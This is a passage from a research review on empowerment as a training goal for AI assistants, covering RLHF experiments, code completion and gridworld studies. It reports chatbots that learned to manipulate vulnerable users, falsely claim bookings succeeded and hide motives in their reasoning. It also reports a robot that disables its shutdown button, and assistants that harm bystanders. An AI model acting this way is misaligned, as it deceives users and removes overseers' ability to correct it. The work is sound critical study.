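| Booking tool fails without the user seeing | Claim success, ignore the error, or talk the user out of booking |
| User is unsure about trying something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks |
| User asks about politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In a further test of the first situation, only 2% of users approved of harmful encouragement. The training data contained hints that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harm with these users and behave properly with everyone else. It could get more reward from the vulnerable users without losing approval from the rest. The result held even when the hints didn't suggest gullibility.

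A self-empowerment reward would also be higher with users who defer to the model, because its replies have more influence, measured in bits, over what they do. But flattery is poor evidence for what such a reward would teach, because a model that always agrees with an opinion already in the conversation gives predictable replies and has no effective empowerment. The booking and advice results are more relevant because they show the model changing what users did. Williams and colleagues admit that their advice scenario was unrealistic, since the simulated users had a good experience after doing something harmful and so rated the chatbot more highly.

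The safeguards tested worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly warns that punishing visible power-seeking could teach a model to seek power discreetly. A later version of that paper cites a 2023 finding that language models fine-tuned to maximise game scores took the most power-seeking actions.

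Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often failed to detect the change in Williams and colleagues' models. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. In its written reasoning, the model usually justified harmful replies as being for the user's own good, so reading that reasoning wouldn't reliably have exposed a motive either.

No real users took part, and conversations in the main experiments lasted only one or two turns. Training with up to ten turns was unstable and didn't make the behaviour noticeably worse. Williams and colleagues cite a study with real people, published the same year by Wen and colleagues, which found that RLHF could lead models to mislead evaluators about whether the models' answers to factual and coding questions were right.

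### How often users already cede their judgement

Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A language model rated each one for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. They measured potential because a transcript seldom shows what a user truly values or what they do afterwards.

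Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

Users usually asked for this kind of help. Some wanted to know exactly what to text a partner, accepted the drafts with few or no changes, and came back for the next message. A self-empowerment reward would be high in such conversations, because the model's output determines what the user does. About 0.018% of all conversations showed signs that users had acted against their own values on the model's advice. Some regretted sending a message it wrote, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Signs that users had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048%. Both figures are probably too low, because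 people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

Users' ratings don't reliably discourage this behaviour. In a separate set of over 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when users had adopted a false belief, perhaps because they hadn't realised it was false, but well below average when they had acted on the advice in ways that went against their values. The potential for disempowerment became more common in these conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't establish why, since the people who leave ratings may have changed as well as the models.

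They also tested a preference model (the kind of reward model used in RLHF) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, they used it to choose the best of up to 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of chosen replies that were disempowering changed little as the number of candidates grew. Adding such a preference model to a self-empowerment reward might therefore do little to counter the incentive to encourage dependence.

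## Does raising the user's empowerment make an assistant helpful?

An assistant rewarded for its own empowerment gets a higher reward when users defer to it. Researchers have also tried rewarding the assistant when the user's actions have more effect. Such an assistant doesn't have to work out what the user wants. The idea has worked in simple games and, more tentatively, in a small study of programmers. But the language-model version may have succeeded because it learns to stop writing when it is unsure, which is a simpler explanation than empowerment.

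### Clearing the way without guessing the goal

An assistant that guesses a person's goal can do harm when it guesses wrong. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that operates four doors. A woman wants to go through door C, but the robot guesses B and opens only that one. A robot that maximised her empowerment would open both B and C. It would leave A shut because she can't fit through it, and D shut because it leads to the same place as C.

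Their method, AvE, adds the person's empowerment to whatever reward the assistant already has:

reward = ordinary reward + c × person's empowerment

The ordinary reward covers general matters such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight on empowerment.

Du and colleagues first tested the idea in a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. It estimated the person's empowerment by simulating 1,000 random sequences of moves and taking the log of the number of different end states. The table shows results from 100 trials with a block on each side of the person.

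| Assistant | Person reaches the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses between two possible goals, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Chooses between two possible goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

The goal-guessing assistants failed when they pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then waited next to it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and neither made any progress. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment avoided this problem, but people took almost twice as many steps with it as with a goal-guessing assistant that had the right shortlist of possible goals. Guessing is therefore better when the possible goals are few and known.

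Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot shared the controls but couldn't see the flags. Estimating empowerment properly would have taken too long during play, so the copilot simulated ten random flights from the current position and measured how widely their end points varied. Players landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's reward included this measure as a bonus, compared with 17% when it didn't. The copilot with the bonus had learned to slow and steady the craft. Players agreed that it made parts of the task easier. They also rated their control higher, but that difference wasn't significant after correction for the number of questions asked.

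The result is only indirect evidence for human empowerment. The player and the copilot steer the same craft, so the spread of random flights doesn't show how much influence the player has. Random disturbances would also increase the spread without giving anyone more control. The copilot also received a reward for landing. When Du and colleagues set the weight on empowerment too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

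### Learning the estimate from play

Random simulations cover less of what could happen as the environment grows. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaces them with ESR, a method that learns to estimate effective empowerment from play. The estimate is the difference between two contrastive scores. Song and colleagues use a similar difference to measure agents, but ESR applies it to the person's actions and uses it as the assistant's reward.

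In AvE's grid with two blocks, both methods eventually did about equally well, but AvE learned faster. With more blocks, up to ten, ESR did better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The next test used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together, with a program trained to imitate a player as the assistant's partner.

| Kitchen | ESR | Infers the partner's reward | AvE | Random moves |
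|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one game in the ring-shaped kitchen, the ESR assistant waited for its partner to put an onion into an empty pot and then added another, although a different pot was nearly full. By following its partner's lead, it increased the effect of the partner's choice. Random moves beat both of the other methods in the cramped room, so the comparison makes ESR look somewhat better than it should. No real people took part in these experiments.

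*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also proves a link between empowerment and getting what one wants:

average reward ≥ (e / β) × √(effective empowerment)

Here e is about 2.718, and β measures how strongly the person favours better actions. For a given β, quadrupling effective empowerment doubles the minimum reward that the theorem guarantees.

The proof assumes that the person can eventually reach every state and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. It also averages over all possible goals as if they were equally likely. Real people care about a few outcomes and are indifferent to most, so an assistant could raise this average while making things harder for the person it is helping. Raising the minimum reward also doesn't guarantee a higher actual reward, which may already be well above that minimum.

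### Empower: finish the predictable part, then stop

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to code completion, in which an assistant suggests the next piece of a program. Their complaint about existing assistants is that a long suggestion often starts well and then builds in a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Their method, Empower, uses no reinforcement learning. It is supervised fine-tuning, and the theory of empowerment only determines where each training example ends:

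1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a language model to calculate how surprising each token after the cut is, as −log₂ of its probability.
3. Add up the surprise token by token, and keep the longest continuation whose total stays under a threshold, η.
4. Train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

The model that measures surprise is the assistant before training. Its input is only the code before each token, not the problem the program is meant to solve.

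Suppose a programmer has typed `for i in range(` and the finished program adds up a list of numbers. The probabilities below are invented.

| Next token | Probability | Total surprise so far |
|---|---|---|
| `len` | 0.97 | 0.04 bits |
| `(` | 0.99 | 0.06 bits |
| `nums` | 0.95 | 0.13 bits |
| `)):` | 0.98 | 0.16 bits |
| new line | 0.99 | 0.18 bits |
| `total` | 0.30 | 1.91 bits |
| `+=` | 0.60 | 2.65 bits |
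| `nums` | 0.70 | 3.16 bits |
| `[i]` | 0.90 | 3.32 bits |
| new line | 0.90 | 3.47 bits |
| `if` | 0.20 | 5.79 bits |

With η at 0.32, the example ends after the first new line, so the assistant learns to finish the loop's opening line and leave the body to the programmer. With η at 4, the assistant also learns to write the line that adds up the numbers, and so decides what the loop is for.

Ellis and colleagues used both thresholds, 0.32 with simulated programmers and 4 with real ones. The lower threshold keeps a continuation only if the model gives the entire continuation a probability above 80%, while the higher one keeps anything above about 6%. They say that Empower "completes the obvious and no more", but this describes the version tested with simulated programmers much better than the one tested with real ones.

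Because the threshold applies to the total, an example can also end where there is no decision to make. If each token of routine code has a probability of 97%, eight tokens add up to 0.35 bits, so a threshold of 0.32 cuts the example off after seven.

### Results with simulated programmers

In simulation, a language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems from LiveCodeBench. At each turn it accepted or rejected a suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens of its own. The table shows the share of problems solved when Gemma 27B was the programmer.

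| Assistant | Empower | Fine-tuned on the next 10 tokens | Fine-tuned on the next 20 tokens | Untrained | Untrained, 10-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 17.6% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 8.6% | 9.2% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 8.8% | 8.6% | 6.2% |

The fine-tuned alternatives learned from the same programs as Empower and differed only in the length of the continuation. Where the examples end therefore matters a good deal, and a short fixed length doesn't give the same benefit. Part of Empower's advantage may come from leaving out the unpredictable parts of the training programs, which included failed solutions. A model trained on a fixed number of tokens has to imitate those parts too.

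When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model simulated the programmer, Empower still solved the most problems with every assistant. Its lead over the best alternative was 11 percentage points for Llama 8B but only 2 for Qwen 8B, about the size of the standard error. The simulated programmer accepted 32% to 49% of Empower's suggestions and 54% to 60% of those from untrained models limited to ten tokens, so a higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean a better program.

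The abstract of the paper's first version reported that Empower raised the success rate by an average of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. The paper's results don't support that average. Compared with fine-tuning on 20 tokens, the mean increase across the three assistants is 117% with Gemma as the programmer and 98% with Llama. Only one pairing, Llama 8B with the Llama programmer, reaches 191%. Ellis and colleagues removed the claim from the abstract they published at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

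They also scored each assistant on a measure that takes effort into account:

score = 0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written) for a correct program, and 0 otherwise

A correct program for which the programmer read 1,000 suggested tokens and wrote 200 scores 0.82, the same as one for which she wrote 400 and read none. Empower had the highest average with every assistant. However, it has no advantage in the typical score of a correct program, which is that average divided by the share of problems solved. With Gemma as the programmer, this score is 0.85 to 0.88 for Empower and 0.89 for the untrained models with a ten-token limit. Empower led because the programmer solved more problems with it, not because each one took less reading and writing, though the extra problems may have needed longer programs.

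Two features of the simulation make it hard to apply these results to people. First, Ellis and colleagues report no runs without an assistant, so the other assistants may have scored low because their suggestions misled the programmer. In that case, part of Empower's gain would come from interfering less. Second, the same language model wrote the training programs and played the programmer. Ellis and colleagues describe Empower as needing only "human-written text", but here the assistant learned to predict the model it would later assist, and a real programmer's habits would be harder to predict.

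### What 18 programmers preferred

The user study compared Llama 8B trained with Empower to the same model without Empower training and limited to 20 tokens. Each participant worked on one of two short Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then with each assistant for 15 minutes. The order of the assistants was random, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

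| | Empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 14 (78%) | 4 (22%) |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 (61%) | 7 (39%) |
| Suggestions per participant | About 208 | About 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

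The preference for Empower is fairly convincing for such a small study. The reported p-value, 0.015, is the chance of at least 14 out of 18 people choosing Empower if people had no preference. Counting equally lopsided results against Empower doubles it to 0.03. The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

The evidence on acceptance is weaker than its p-value of 0.0002 suggests. A standard test gives about that figure if it treats all of the roughly 9,700 suggestions as independent, but the data came from only 18 people, each with their own habits.

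Participants may simply have liked being interrupted less. Empower showed each person about 9,100 characters of suggestions and the untrained model about 27,400, estimated by multiplying the number of suggestions by their average length. People accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 each compared with 21. If accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% of what they accepted from the untrained model. Even so, 17 of the 18 participants said they had to delete the untrained model's text more often.

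The study shows that participants preferred Empower, but not whether it helped them write better programs, because the published results don't include how many of them solved their problem with each assistant, or how quickly. All of them had also spent 25 minutes on the problem before either assistant became available, so they may already have had a plan and wanted help only with the typing. A programmer who is stuck might prefer a longer suggestion, even a flawed one.

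The study can't show whether Empower's stopping rule is better than another, because the untrained model had never learned where to stop. The assistants trained on fixed lengths would have been a more direct comparison, but Ellis and colleagues used them only in simulation. They chose the untrained model and the threshold of 4 because people in a pilot study tended to prefer them.

### Is a surprising token an influential one?

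Ellis and colleagues connect their rule to effective empowerment through an inequality. Given the code so far,

I(next token; later text) = H(next token) − H(next token given later text) ≤ H(next token)

Entropy is never negative, so the mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the next token. The estimate of this entropy uses a single example, the surprise of the token the programmer actually wrote. If the next token is almost certain, it can carry almost no information about what follows, so the assistant might as well type it and let the programmer move on to a choice that matters.

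The inequality supports skipping predictable text, but it doesn't show that a surprising token matters. Suppose a programmer is equally likely to call a variable `n`, `size`, `count` or `length`. The choice has 2 bits of entropy, even though the program runs the same with any of these names. A few lines later, she has a 90% chance of writing `<` and a 10% chance of writing `<=`. That choice has only 0.47 bits of entropy, but the wrong operator could make the program fail.

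The result depends heavily on what counts as the later state. If it is the program's text, including the token just typed, the text shows which token the programmer chose. H(next token given later text) is then zero, and the mutual information equals the full entropy. This makes the estimate exact, but empowerment now counts the choice of a variable's name as influence. If the later state is what the program does, the name has no influence, and the upper limit of 2 bits is far above the true value of zero. Under either definition, surprise is not a good guide to the decisions a programmer cares about.

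An experiment with 30 programmers illustrates the difference. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave them AI-written code containing mistakes and highlighted some of the tokens. Highlighting the tokens that were least likely according to the model was no better than highlighting nothing. Highlighting the tokens that other programmers had tended to edit made people faster and their changes more precise. In one program, the highlighting based on probabilities marked a function name that was unusual but not necessarily wrong, while the highlighting based on edits marked a 1 that should have been −1.

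Predictable tokens can matter too. Someone who nearly always writes `<` has low effective empowerment at that point, like the person who always presses the left button. But she can still write `<=`, and in the rare cases when she needs to, an assistant that fills in `<` for her makes a mistake more likely.

### Stopping when unsure, without the theory

Researchers had proposed similar rules for code completion without mentioning empowerment. *An Empirical Study on the Usage of Transformer Models for Code Completion* (2021) found that a model's confidence predicted well whether its completion was correct, and suggested showing only completions with confidence above a threshold such as 0.9. Confidence was also higher for shorter completions, so such a threshold tends to shorten suggestions by itself. HonestCoder, the system in *Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs*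 (2024), shows a program only when the model's confidence is high enough.

These systems decide whether to show a finished suggestion. *When Neural Code Completion Models Size up the Situation* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) came closer to Empower by stopping a suggestion partway through. Two doctoral students judged a small model's completions of Java code. They would have accepted 46.7% of ordinary completions, but only 4.2% of those that continued from a wrong token. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to stop the model when its next token was likely to be wrong. The acceptance rate stayed the same or rose at five of the six settings they tested.

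Comparing the time a suggestion takes to read with the time it might save explains why this helps. If reading a suggestion takes one second and a good one saves five, a suggestion is worth showing when it has more than a 20% chance of being good. *R-U-SURE?* (2023) develops this approach by choosing suggestions that would be most useful on average across the programs the user might have in mind. The time lost and saved then determines how cautious the assistant should be. The theory behind Empower doesn't determine its threshold, and Ellis and colleagues chose the one for their user study by asking people.

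The two explanations make different predictions only where a token's importance doesn't match how hard it is to predict. A rule based on influence should let the assistant choose an unimportant variable name even when it is unsure, and make it stop at an important comparison even when it could predict it. A rule based on confidence would do the opposite, and so does Empower, because it measures only surprise. Its results are therefore evidence for stopping when unsure. They would support empowerment specifically only if an assistant that took account of a token's effects did even better.

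A test that needs less compute would leave the assistant untrained and cut off each suggestion once its total surprise passed the threshold. If that worked as well, the benefit would come from the cutoff rather than from training. The published experiments include neither comparison. Empower does provide a way to use ordinary programs to teach a model when to stop, without ratings, records of accepted suggestions or a separate classifier.

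### Beyond competition problems

All the evidence for Empower comes from short, self-contained programming problems. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that everyday code differs in style and difficulty, and that the method may need a better estimate of what a programmer will write there. They expect it to extend to writing assistants and to agents that take a step whenever they can predict that the user would take it. No independent team appears to have published a replication of the user study or a test of either extension.

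Later work has adopted the aim more than the method. Sharma and colleagues call for preference models that include empowerment as a training signal, since ratings given right after a conversation may miss its longer-term effects. They use "empowerment" more broadly, to cover beliefs and values, which predicting a user's next token doesn't measure.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that channel capacity ignores whether people attain their goals, the limits of their reasoning, and how to weigh several people's interests. It proposes an objective that accounts for these, still without guessing anyone's goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a person can have high empowerment and reach none of their goals. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) considers how bystanders may lose influence when an assistant empowers its user.

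## What can go wrong when human empowerment is the goal?

Empower uses human empowerment only to decide where a code suggestion should end. Others have proposed it as a main goal for robots and even superhuman AI. The formula leaves out what people want and who else is affected, and those omissions matter much more when empowerment is the main goal.

### The case for empowering people

*Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017), by Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani, is an early proposal to replace Isaac Asimov's fictional laws with rules about empowerment. Asimov's laws tell a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to protect itself, but a robot can follow them only if it understands words such as "harm". Salge and Polani's substitute doesn't require the robot to understand language. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe it as a combination of three rules of thumb,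 one of which is to keep the human's empowerment high. A robot that locked someone in a cupboard would break that rule even if it had no concept of harm.

Jacob Cannell's online essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) goes further and concludes that a safe AI only has to empower people and doesn't need a detailed model of their values, because almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more knowledge, health, wealth and influence. Such an AI would be built much like a selfish one, but would maximise people's empowerment instead of its own.

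Cannell acknowledges that this similarity would make the two kinds of AI hard to tell apart by what they said or did, since both would start by gathering knowledge and resources. Cannell suggests testing both kinds in sealed simulations and examining their internal workings.

One commenter objected that an AI trained to empower humans would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell agreed that long-term empowerment favours saving, and suggested that the AI could learn people's short-term wishes separately. The AI would then still have to learn some human values, which is why the title includes "almost".

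The same commenter asked how the formula would distinguish giving someone resources from brainwashing them to want more power, since both could leave them with more influence for the rest of their lives. Cannell replied that a superhuman AI could produce wealth for a person more easily than it could turn them into someone who produces it. That may be true, but it doesn't address cases where the person's own wishes limit their influence, such as when they want to give their money away.

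Cannell accepts that the AI would eventually want to change some aspects of people's minds, and finds it plausible that it would want them to move their minds into computers and reduce the biological population. Cannell argues that these changes would probably be in people's long-term interest. People who disagreed might be unable to stop them, because Cannell also sees no use in making an AI accept correction if empowerment is already the right goal.

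### Does influence mean getting what you want?

Cannell's argument depends on empowerment being a good guide to whether people can reach their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues examine this for a person who has one of N possible goals and a fixed number of steps to reach it. They prove that

floor set by goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information her actions do carry ≤ empowerment

The two inequalities on the right hold because her goal can affect events only through her actions. Events therefore can't contain more information about her goal than about her actions, and her empowerment is the maximum information they can contain about her actions.

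To see why the inequality on the left holds, suppose an observer guesses the person's goal by checking which goal the events fulfilled. Assuming that no course of events fulfils more than one goal, the guess is right whenever the person succeeds. If she has two equally likely goals and reaches the one she wants 90% of the time, the observer is wrong at most 10% of the time. By Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits uncertainty when errors are rare, at most 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the events must have revealed at least 0.53 bits.

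Someone who reliably reaches her goals must therefore have a good deal of empowerment. But the reverse doesn't hold, as two counterexamples show.

In the first example, a person has three steps to enter one of four rooms. One assistant blocks the rooms but gives her a board of seven switches that affect nothing she wants. At each step, she can flip a switch or wait, so she has eight choices per step and 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. Another assistant disables the switches and opens the rooms. She can now enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one, which makes 13 histories, or 3.7 bits.

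| What the assistant does | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of reaching her room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the rooms, enables the switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Opens the rooms, disables the switches | 3.7 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

An assistant rewarded for her empowerment would choose the switches. Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit. A programmer's choice between equally good variable names is a small example of the same problem.

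Effective empowerment would score the switches at zero if she ignored them, but AvE would still count them because its random simulations would include flipping them.

The second counterexample shows that goal revelation can be high even when the person never attains her goal. Suppose a remote control has one button for a light and one for a heater, and each works 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing. 90% of the time, someone watching the room learns which one the person wanted, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If the wires are swapped and she keeps pressing the same buttons, she gets heat when she wants light and light when she wants heat. An observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what she wants. An assistant rewarded for goal revelation would therefore get the same reward for either remote, because of the same relabelling property that made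 UpSkill's labels interchangeable.

The counterexample works only if the person can't adapt or the wiring keeps changing, because a real person would soon start pressing the other button. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) had already seen this problem when keys were randomly reassigned. Reddy and colleagues assume that people give more erratic commands when an interface is unintuitive, so they reward the assistant when commands depend consistently on the situation. Rewarding goal attainment directly doesn't require that assumption.

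Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each state, the person had eight actions, which led to five outcomes with random probabilities. Every outcome was a possible goal, and she chose the action most likely to achieve her goal. The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in 57.8% of the environments. The state with the highest goal revelation also had the highest attainment floor in 41.8%.

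Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this to a coin flip, but picking one of 50 states at random would match only 2% of the time. On average, the best state by the attainment floor ranked above about 96% of states for goal revelation. The measures therefore agree fairly well when every outcome is something a person might want. The simulation had no useless switches or swapped wires, and adding either could remove the agreement. Agreement also weakened as the number of actions and outcomes grew, and a conversation with a chatbot has far more of both.

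The proofs apply to both language models and robots if the situation fits their assumptions. Conversations often don't fit, because people change their minds partway through and a chatbot sees little of their circumstances. The counterexamples also can't show how often a language model rewarded for human empowerment would offer people useless choices.

### Measuring power by the goals people can reach

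*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, proposes rewarding goal attainment without guessing anyone's actual goal. For each goal a person might have, the AI estimates the chance that she would reach it if she tried, reduced slightly for each step of delay. Her power in bits is

power = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of (chance of reaching the goal)^ζ

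The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. At that value, someone who can reach either of two goals with certainty has 1 bit of power. Someone who can pursue any of four goals but succeeds half the time has log₂(4 × 0.5²), or 0 bits.

If the four rooms are the only possible goals, opening them gives the person 2 bits of power, and the switches add nothing. Swapping the remote control's wires also removes all the power the remote gave her.

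The estimate allows for human error, which channel capacity ignores. Cannell gives an extreme example of what can happen when human error is ignored. Some fairly short sequences of characters would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency if you typed them now. By the simplest version of the formula, you have almost as much control over that money as over the money in your bank account, even though you have no way of finding the right characters.

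Allowing for mistakes also limits how many options the AI offers. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other single option.

| Options offered | Chance she picks the one she wants | Power, with ζ at 2 | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 1.6 bits | 2.0 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.4 bits | 4.2 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.5 bits | 6.6 bits |

An AI that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as it could, while one that maximised power would offer 19. Heitzig and Potham present this limit as a way to avoid overwhelming people, but a person given 19 options would still pick wrongly nearly half the time. With ζ at 3, the best number of options falls to 9 or 10, and the person picks correctly about 70% of the time.

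The AI would also sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. Obeying at once gives a discounted success rate of 89%. Asking her to confirm once, and starting again if her answers differ, raises it to 96.4%. Asking twice gives 95.8%, less than asking once, because of the extra delay.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) tested an earlier version in one small gridworld, where a locked door stood between a simulated person and her goal. The robot didn't know her goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows the method can work when someone specifies the whole world and its possible goals in advance.

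### What the AI still has to know

To use this measure, an AI needs a list of goals a person might have, but it doesn't have to know her actual goal. It must also predict how she would pursue each goal and what would happen if she did. Heitzig and Potham hope to get the possible goals from the general knowledge in language models, without collecting data about individuals.

Mistakes in these predictions could make the AI rate an action as helpful when it isn't. If it overestimates a person's ability to use a complicated tool, for example, it will count the tool as an increase in her power. Heitzig and Potham call this "wishful thinking". To limit the damage, their AI would favour high-scoring actions but not always take the top one.

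The list of goals matters just as much. Suppose every arrangement of the switches counts as a separate goal. In three steps, the person can reach 64 arrangements, which gives her 6 bits of power, ignoring the small penalty for delay. With the rooms open and the switches disabled, she can reach any of four rooms or stay where she is, which gives her only 2.3 bits. The AI therefore chooses the switches again, even though it is now maximising goal attainment. Someone has to make a value judgement about which differences between outcomes matter to people.

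Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot rewarded for attainment can exploit the choice of goals. They say a companion manuscript covers this problem, a possible fix, and what each measure encourages when an AI maximises it. That manuscript doesn't appear to be public yet.

Even with a good list, the measure can encourage behaviour that many people would consider unsafe. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis of a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, the robot usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destroying the robot would permanently deprive people of its help and so reduce their power. If it considered its help valuable enough, it might disable the pause button too. Unlike the agents in the power-seeking theorems, this robot would resist shutdown to preserve the power of the people trying to shut it down.

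The robot might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate, or gain more power for itself than it gave to anyone else. In research, for example, it might share findings that only it could understand. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that these effects are undesirable, since they would occur only when total human power, by their measure, increased. But the measure depends on the AI's model of people, so a mistake in that model could lead the AI to resist the people trying to correct it.

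### When helping one person harms another

An assistant can also empower its user at someone else's expense. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in five-by-five grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal, which moves to a new square whenever they reach it. Boxes can block their way, and the assistant can move the boxes.

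Yang and colleagues trained one type of assistant to increase the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps. Another type inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. Neither received any reward for the bystander's empowerment. A layout counted as disempowering if the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. For each type, the table gives the percentage of 100 layouts that were disempowering.

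| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two rewards gave similar results for assistants that had to stand next to a box to move it. The differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, unlike those in the last two.

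Yang and colleagues think that when the assistant could freeze the bystander, the goal-inferring version did so to stop movements it treated as interference. The other version estimated the user's empowerment by simulating a bystander who moved at random, so it already allowed for those movements and had less reason to prevent them. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately, for example by changing how the simulated bystander moved.

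By the paper's definition, the percentages count any loss, however small, so an assistant that had no consistent effect on bystanders could still score around 50%. The baseline is an assistant that acts at random, which will presumably sometimes freeze the bystander, so in the last row an assistant can look harmless just by freezing the bystander less often. That may partly explain the 27%, and it makes the 96% more striking.

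The assistants caused harm in several ways. One that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode when trained with the empowerment reward, but not with goal inference. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them would not have helped the user.

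One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts where people had to collect a key before reaching a goal. An assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Rewarding the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference to it in the rest. Bystanders reached their goals more often, but users reached theirs significantly less often. The sum gives both people equal weight, and it isn't obvious how to decide whether a personal assistant should treat strangers as equal to its user.

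Heitzig and Potham would give more weight to whoever has least power. They combine everyone's power as

total = −log₂ of the sum, over all people, of 2^(−ξ × person's power)

where a larger ξ gives more protection to the least powerful. With ξ at 1, if two people have 1 bit each, no gain to one of them can make up for reducing the other to zero. But the protection weakens as more people benefit. If three people have 1 bit each, taking away one person's last bit increases the total as long as each of the other two ends up with more than 2 bits. To protect one person's last choice against any possible gains to a million others, ξ would have to be about 20.

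The percentages from these small grids don't measure how often a language model would harm bystanders, but the conditions that cause the problem also exist outside grids. Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the manager's coworkers to arrange their own work. A language model that only answers questions has fewer ways to interfere with other people than one that can edit calendars or shared code.

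### Choosing to have fewer options

People often give up options on purpose. In a comment on Cannell's essay, Stephen Zhao gave the examples of tourists boarding a deep-sea submarine and protesters letting someone tie them to a tree. An assistant that kept all their options open would stop them from doing what they had chosen to do. Zhao also pointed to the *Lunar Lander* copilot that hovered instead of landing because a craft on the ground can reach fewer places.

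Cannell replied that the copilot looked only a short way ahead. If the craft had limited fuel and its pilot had years of work to do after landing, landing safely would empower the pilot most. Cannell thinks empowerment is a good proxy for what people want only over the long term.

An experiment described in Cannell's essay supports the point about short horizons. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained an assistant to maximise the number of states that another agent, the leader, could reach. When the assistant planned far enough ahead, it stepped aside to let the leader go through a tunnel to a reward. With a shorter horizon, it blocked the tunnel, because the leader would have had fewer options inside.

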